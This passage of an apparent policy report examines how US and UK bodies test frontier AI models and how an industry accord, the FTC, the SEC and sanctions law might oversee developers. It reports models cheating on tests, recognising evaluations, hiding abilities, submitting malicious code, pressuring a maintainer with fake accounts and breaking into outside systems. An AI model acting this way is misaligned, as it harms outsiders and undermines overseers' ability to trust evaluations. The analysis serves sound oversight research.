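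Evaluators then try to get the best performance they can from the model, which is called elicitation. They give it tools and software that lets it repeatedly act and check the results, and they set how many tokens it can use on each task. A low token limit or poorly designed software can make a strong model look weak. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons like these.

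Scoring can also go wrong, because a model may get the right answer by a forbidden method, such as looking up a published solution. The security firm Irregular found instruction violations when it tested GLM-5.3, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Someone therefore has to read the records of successful runs as well as count them.

Finally, evaluators need a comparison, since a score of 40 per cent means little by itself. They can use other models' scores, or the time a human expert would need for the same task.

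### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as GovConExec reported. The American models did better on almost all of them. In a statement that NIST published with the results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Because CAISI is under Lutnick, a reader could fairly wonder whether it would have published the opposite finding.

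The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) released in May gives better grounds for trust. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, and CAISI committed itself to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing any results. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
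| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched the American ones on the public exams but fell well behind on the two non-public sets of tasks. One possible reason is that developers train on public questions, or on text that discusses them. The hacking score is less certain, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges on DeepSeek's model and estimated its results on the rest.

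To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory, that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points:

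10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two months. Both figures depend on the tasks chosen, but CAISI's tasks are harder to train for. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

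CAISI and AISI together tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two offices published their first findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not hinder the tests.

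One benchmark contained 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run any code the attacker chooses, for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The other test, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

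So a week was enough time to give a useful warning before the weights became public. But Moonshot is a Chinese company, so American officials could only warn defenders. The offices called their results preliminary, and their overall score for Kimi K3 came from the V8 benchmark alone.

### Britain's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is the best public source on a recent government test of American frontier models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI had planted a weak route in The Last Ones but did not plant one here, so a model had to find its own way through a network that followed many standard defensive practices.

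Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

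Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, and the network had no security team, which might well have noticed an intruder probing its systems for 15 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup error that gave the models extra access to internal systems. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker who had already gained some access would. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break into one.

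Other conditions, including a lack of internet access, limited the models, and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's evidence mainly concerns the second criterion.

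The choice of target affects how large a model's improvement appears. Irregular, a private firm, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 per cent of the firm's "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. On Zero Energy, which a model either completes or doesn't, the same improvement looked like a jump from complete failure to complete success.

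### What a test cannot settle

A success proves that a model can do something under the test's conditions. A failure proves much less. Suppose Kimi K3's true chance of completing The Last Ones is one in ten, which fits its single success. The chance that ten attempts would all fail is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

Evaluators would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no successes. Attackers can also make more than ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and many criminals could afford that many at prices like those for Zero Energy.

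It's also hard to know why a model failed. According to The Decoder, tests on AISI's ranges can't distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to keep a long plan together. Someone could later supply the planning with better software around the model. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, inexpensive added software removed the differences between models in Booz Allen's ranking. Booz Allen has something to sell here, so its figures need independent checking, but the same thing happens routinely when developers improve their coding agents. Further training can also change a model's abilities.

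Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and still be dangerous, and a model that hides its abilities would look weaker than it is. An accident at AISI gave some evidence of this problem. AISI was comparing two ranges, with seven models and 122 runs, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. Its October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could therefore reflect better conduct, better detection of tests, or both. The accident also showed that government testers can endanger outsiders if they don't contain the model.

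The 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows are enough to run tests that already exist. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November, because the range was ready. Thirty days would not be enough to build another range like Zero Energy, and would leave little time to recruit volunteers for an uplift study or to try many ways of retraining the model. If an early result surprised the evaluators, they would have to skip some follow-up tests.

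Tests also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, that length would have more than doubled while AISI was building Zero Energy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag challenges are becoming too easy to distinguish the best models, and recommends ranges with active defenders. Such ranges would be more realistic but take longer to build.

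### Could the government test every frontier model?

Computing power is probably the smaller obstacle. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. A hosted model runs on its developer's machines, and CAISI rented cloud chips to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Bigger experiments, such as retraining a model to see what abilities emerge, would cost far more and require the weights or the developer's cooperation.

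Skilled people are scarcer. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40, with nothing left for equipment or outside experts. Epoch AI's projections imply an average of at least 57 new models a year above 10^26 operations from 2027 to 2029, which would leave CAISI about $175,000 for each. Testing would be much more manageable if the law covered only the few strongest models. The NSA and the national laboratories could share the work, though their capacity for it is not public. Britain has what the UK government calls the largest government-backed testing team in the world, yet the first models tested on even its hardest range completed it.

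Today a company that dislikes CAISI's findings can usually ignore them. If mandatory review meant that a poor result could keep a product off the market, the company would question the choice of tasks, the scoring and the testers' independence. CAISI's current duties would make its independence hard to defend, because besides testing the industry's models, it is supposed to be the industry's main contact in government and help secure American dominance in international standards. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and split the commission in two in 1974.

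## The White House accord with AI companies

The government has few testers of its own, so the companies that build frontier models do much of the checking themselves. On 29 September 2026 six of these companies signed an accord at the White House. Each promised to monitor its models, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A task force of senior officials has since agreed deadlines with the companies, the first being 31 December.

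### What the companies signed

Mascellino describes the accord as two pages long, with one page for signatures. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though the press usually calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, because Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term "AI" with it, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. In AI research, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people.

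The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump signed too. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, did not. All six companies made the same promises, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out as four layers:

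- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that get into computer systems they were not meant to enter.
- An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
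- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law one day, and promised to follow them whether or not that happens.

Incidents that AI companies had reported clearly prompted the clause about models entering other systems. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The pre-release review under Trump's June executive order would not catch such incidents. The Accord covers training and several kinds of danger, so on paper it fills a large gap.

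The government promised nothing in the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump had said earlier that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He said this at a public event, and he or a later president could abandon that position.

The most important omission is a standard for what counts as safe. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, a developer's policy might be to test for biological dangers once, at the end of training. If it ran that test properly, it would pass the audit, even if the model had become dangerous months earlier and engineers had been using it since. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or delay a release after a bad result, or to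 show the audit to the government or the public. They also cover only models, so they don't apply to Nvidia's main business of selling chips.

President Biden obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, including commitments to test models before release and protect their weights. More companies joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used the public record to score 16 of the companies against their promises. The average score was 52 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting weights.

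### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Within days he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom Trump had chosen to run the federal personnel office.

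The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

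The Force made its first demand before that meeting. An Anthropic model undergoing tests had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force then told AI companies to report any "rogue behavior" and fix it immediately. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action."

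This went beyond the Accord, since the companies had promised to fix problems but not to report them to the government. No federal statute requires such reports. A binding rule would need to define an incident and set a deadline, as California did in a 2025 law that gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Without a definition, "rogue behavior" could mean anything from a break-in to a model that ignores an instruction during a test, so a cautious company might report everything while another might report only incidents that were about to become public.

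The Force has no power of its own over companies, but its members' other jobs give them the power to hurt a company that ignores it. Ferguson's commission can sue companies, and Michael's department is a major customer.

### The December deadlines

The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies and the Force agreed on some, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring auditors, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) recounts from a Semafor report. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list that the White House published that evening:

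| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

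Few firms have audited frontier models, so four weeks is very little time to find a qualified auditor. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have nothing definite to audit against. If the auditor helps to write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum.

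Outsiders will be able to check some of these commitments, such as whether a company has announced a roadmap by New Year. But as Stan points out, the companies have no deadline for completing an audit, and they agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting.

### If a company breaks its promise

Suppose a signatory hires an auditor on time, the auditor finds that the company's monitoring missed half of its training runs, and the board does nothing. The government might never find out, because under the Accord the auditor reports to the board committee. Officials would have to ask for the report, or hear about it from an employee or the press.

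If the government did find out that a company had broken its promise, it could not sue to enforce the Accord itself. A contract normally requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise, and the government gave nothing. Customers could not sue to enforce it either, because the company made its promise to no one in particular.

Publicity about a broken commitment would do a company some harm. Hospitals and banks care whether a supplier keeps its word, and a rival could advertise its own clean audit. But most users choose a model for its price and quality, and a scandal requires a visible failure, such as a missed deadline. A weak audit is harder to report if nobody has published it.

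Federal agencies could also stop buying from the company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that officials will use their position as a customer to punish a supplier, and most of the signatories probably fear losing military work more than bad press.

Commerce could send another export letter. Anthropic is particularly exposed because its separate June commitments are already backed by that threat. To send a letter to any of the other five companies, officials would need a reason related to exports, and neglecting an audit wouldn't qualify. However, the export statute gives courts so little room for review that a weak reason might be enough.

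A company takes a greater legal risk by making a false statement to the public than by breaking a promise to the President. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it would have a strong case against a company that advertised an independent audit that never took place. It would have a weaker case against a company that meant to hire an auditor on time and failed, because that company has not clearly deceived anybody unless it went on presenting itself as compliant. The company could also argue that the White House published the December dates and the company did not. Ferguson leads the FTC and helped to agree the deadlines. His role makes the threat of a case more credible, but he may be reluctant to declare his own project a failure.

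### What gives a self-regulatory organisation its force

Under the Accord, a company that dislikes a new standard can ignore it or stop attending the meetings. Stockbrokers solved this problem with a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. It inspects their records and can fine or expel a firm and bar a broker from the industry.

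Expulsion is a serious punishment because federal law forbids most brokerage firms to deal with the public unless they belong to FINRA. Congress authorised bodies like FINRA in the Maloney Act of 1938, but firms could stay out of FINRA's predecessor until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It approves most new rules, can change existing ones, and hears appeals from members whom FINRA has punished. A member who loses that appeal can go to a federal court.

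Companies could not create such a body by agreement, because only Congress can make it illegal to do business without joining. The Constitution also limits how far private firms may govern their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for the whole industry. FINRA has survived such challenges largely because the SEC has final authority over its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case.

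Congress could forbid companies to train or sell frontier AI models above some threshold unless they belonged to a body like FINRA, and require a federal agency to approve that body's rules. But FINRA has thousands of members and can do without any one of them, while a body with six members would find it hard to expel Google. The six could also write rules that suited themselves and burdened newcomers, so the supervising agency would have to be strong enough to reject such rules.

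Nuclear power offers an example of self-regulation without compulsory membership. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade their plants. Every operator joined, because they feared that another accident anywhere could close all their reactors, and because a poor grade could raise a plant's insurance costs. AI companies may have a similar fear of accidents, since a disaster caused by one model would lead to new laws for all of them. But a utility that ignored the Institute also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut down its reactor, and AI companies have no equivalent regulator.

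### Antitrust limits on joint safety rules

Competitors can also break antitrust law by agreeing on limits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone they injure can sue for three times the loss. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including price-fixing and plain agreements to produce less. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

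Companies can't defend an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried this after it forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because their race had become unsafe would face the same objection. They can, however, lobby Congress together for a law that slows all of them down, since antitrust law allows companies to petition the government jointly.

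Most of the Accord carries little antitrust risk, because each company runs its own controls and hires its own auditor. Shared methods for testing models would probably be lawful too, if the companies developed them through a fair process. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, who had packed a meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a national safety code. If the six signatories adopted a standard that no open-weight model could meet, developers of such models might bring a similar claim. The riskiest agreement would be a joint promise to wait 60 days before each release or not to train above a certain size, because it would directly restrict what customers can buy.

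Trump's signature does not remove this risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to sue over a particular agreement. But customers, competitors and state attorneys general could still sue, and a later administration could reverse that decision. Congress can give firmer protection, as it has for certain voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

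### Arguments for and against the Accord

Supporters can point to the Accord's speed, since the companies and the Force went from a signed text to dated commitments in about nine weeks, whereas an agency often takes more than a year to write an ordinary rule. The companies also know more than officials about how their models fail, and they can change a standard at their next meeting without waiting for Congress. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026).

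Companies sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues reported. They also found that the signatories were already taking some of the promised steps or had committed to them earlier. The Accord is therefore easier to keep, but it changes less than it seems to. It should matter most at the companies that had been doing the least, which also have the most reason to interpret its terms loosely.

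Critics mainly object that the accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the recent hacking incidents were a reason not to rely so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, called for legal liability and regulation instead. Officials can apply the informal pressure described above at their discretion, so they could overlook a broken promise by a company they like and punish a minor lapse by one they don't.

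The most important terms may also stay private. The public can read the Accord, unlike the August framework for pre-release review, but has no right to see an auditor's findings or its contract, which determines what the auditor may examine. The board committee may also be a weak check. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace any director who presses too hard.

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to please that client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck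 some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories in this group then polluted less.

An AI audit requires more judgement than a pollution reading, so an auditor who wants to please the client has more room to do so. Some bills in Congress would have government-approved bodies verify companies' safety claims. The Force could achieve part of this without a statute by asking the six companies to pay into a common fund that assigns their auditors, and to publish a summary of each audit. So far it has asked each company only to hire an auditor.

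## Powers that existing agencies already hold

Two weeks after the Accord's signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about their safety incidents. The companies can withdraw from the Accord, but a court can order them to comply with the FTC's demands. Other civilian agencies have authority over developers under laws that Congress wrote for securities, sanctions, foreign takeovers and hacking.

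Lawyers disagree about how broadly to apply such laws. The Institute for Law & AI's survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) concludes, in short, that the government could not track and license frontier models and chips without new legislation. It ranks the FTC's consumer-protection powers and the emergency economic powers among the more promising partial substitutes, and foreign-investment review lower. The Center for American Progress's *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more ambitious, urging agencies to use every tool they have. The two surveys partly address different questions, because an agency can do a lot about particular harms from AI without being able to license anything.

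### The FTC and misleading claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

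Deception is usually easier to prove. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53 per cent accurate in independent testing. A frontier developer would risk a similar FTC action if it called a model safe while holding test results that showed otherwise. But it would not be deceiving anyone if it published the bad results and released the model anyway.

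Unfairness might cover that developer, but the FTC has retreated from an attempt to hold an AI company responsible for what users could do with its product. In 2024 it charged Rytr, whose writing service could generate fake customer reviews, although the complaint identified no fake review that a user had posted. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and in December 2025, when he was chairman, the FTC set aside the order. Holland & Knight (2026) links the agency's current approach to the administration's AI Action Plan, which aims to limit legal theories that could impede innovation while leaving the FTC free to pursue misleading claims.

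In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would widen the idea of deception. Under it, companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their models' answers to serve what the FTC calls "undisclosed ideological objectives". The proposal is about political bias, but the reasoning could extend to safety. A developer that secretly weakened its model's answers about computer security might have misled paying customers, but disclosing the restriction would greatly reduce its legal risk.

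For a first offence the FTC can usually order a company to stop but can't fine it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's practice of going straight to federal court to win money back for consumers, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants Congress to restore that power. At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, warned against extending the FTC's mandate into AI regulation.

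Settlement orders can be much tougher, and they commonly last 20 years. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The agency could seek similar terms from a frontier developer, such as regular outside testing, and fine it for any later breach. The FTC would first have to show a violation or find a company willing to settle.

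Congress can make this process quicker by writing a specific duty into law. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, and to do so within 48 hours of a request (FTC, 2026). The FTC has no comparable safety rule to enforce against frontier developers.

### Demands for information

Under section 6(b) of the same Act, the FTC can order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships, according to BABL AI's *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Investments and Partnerships*. In September 2025 it asked seven chatbot companies how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The FTC probably kept both groups small because an agency generally needs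 White House clearance before it sends the same questions to ten or more companies.

The United States has fewer than ten leading frontier developers, so the FTC could ask all of them what they are training, how they use unreleased models and which safety tests those models failed. This would restore much of the reporting that Biden's 2023 order required. But the FTC can't publish trade secrets, and collecting this information would not give it any power over the models.

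The October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are civil investigative demands, which the FTC uses to look for violations. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the FTC must go to court if the company refuses to comply. The FTC opened the investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after AI agents had hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

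Each demand in the FTC's investigation runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. These details come from *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), which relies on one unnamed source for them. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation extends to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

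The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, which would be a conventional deception case. The hacking fits consumer law less well, because Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models broke into in July, was the victim of a test and had not relied on an advertisement. To call the test unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, perhaps to people whose data was on the servers.

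### What a developer must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the Securities Act of 1933. The prospectus must describe the material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If the prospectus contains a material falsehood or omission, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The SEC can also bring cases over false statements by private companies. In 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers in fact handled.

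Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, devotes 90 pages to risk, including "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). One of the risks concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A company that uses AI to do AI research may start to improve its models faster than it can keep them under control. Anthropic therefore set a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, or two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

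Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and by how fast its research was moving overall. It also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the technical report on its newest model that this model had not met the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true because the later one relies on a forecast.

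Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Securities law therefore probably prompted, or at least sped up, a disclosure that no federal AI law required. A company has good reason to correct a prospectus within days because investors may sue if it doesn't, but the companies in the Accord face no such threat if they leave a safety claim out of date.

But the disclosure did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Zinner reports that METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and calculated from the private version that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97.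 Investors have little reason to object to such redactions, since they profit if Anthropic keeps its lead.

The SEC can hold up a share sale if the prospectus is misleading, but a company that fully describes a dangerous project can sell its shares and carry on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Even a fully candid prospectus would not let the SEC intervene on safety grounds. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor checked the prospectus for accuracy.

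CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* (2026) reported that trading in Anthropic's shares was due to begin on 19 November. Listed companies must file regular reports and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The disclosure rule would almost certainly cover the theft of a frontier model's weights, but it might not cover a model's attack on somebody else's network, because the rule concerns incidents on the company's own systems.

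### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. The Supreme Court has held that the law does not authorise tariffs, but most American sanctions rest on it. In December 2024, for example, the Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation that it accused of using generative AI to spread election disinformation for Russian military intelligence. Americans, including AI companies, may not do business with the organisation.

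Congress barred the President from using the Act to stop "informational materials", such as books, films and artworks, from crossing the border. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. An AI model's answers are also information, but the Treasury has long excluded from the exception works that do not yet exist when the parties make their deal. A chatbot composes each answer after the customer asks, so the Treasury could treat the answers as a made-to-order service. The exception would more plausibly cover published weights, which already exist, if a court accepted that a file of numbers for running software resembles a book.

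Lawyers can also argue over what counts as a foreign interest. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets because the intended beneficiaries were foreigners. Frontier developers have foreign customers, and many have foreign investors, so an aggressive administration could argue that almost any of their dealings involves a foreign interest. It would still have to show that the threat comes from abroad. That is easy if Chinese hackers are using the model, but hard if the worry is that the model might escape its American developer's control.

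Commerce uses IEEPA to keep risky foreign technology out of the country. Under a 2019 executive order by Trump, it can forbid transactions in information technology from companies controlled or directed by a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Commerce could use the same rules against DeepSeek's hosted service. It would struggle to remove copies of DeepSeek's weights that Americans have already downloaded, and it couldn't use these rules against an American company's own model.

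A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would give officials more information about AI training inside the United States. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large AI models that could assist in hacking. A foreign developer that rents chips in Virginia needs no export licence, so this report might be the government's only notice of the training run. Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024, but no final rule has appeared since.

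The proposal's identity checks come from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, and its reports on AI training come from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded. Commerce could still finish the rule requiring identity checks. IEEPA is probably broad enough to support the reports too, but no presidential order now tells Commerce to require them. Even a finished rule would miss foreign developers that rent computing power through a convincing American front company, and it would not cover American developers.

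### Investment in and out of the country

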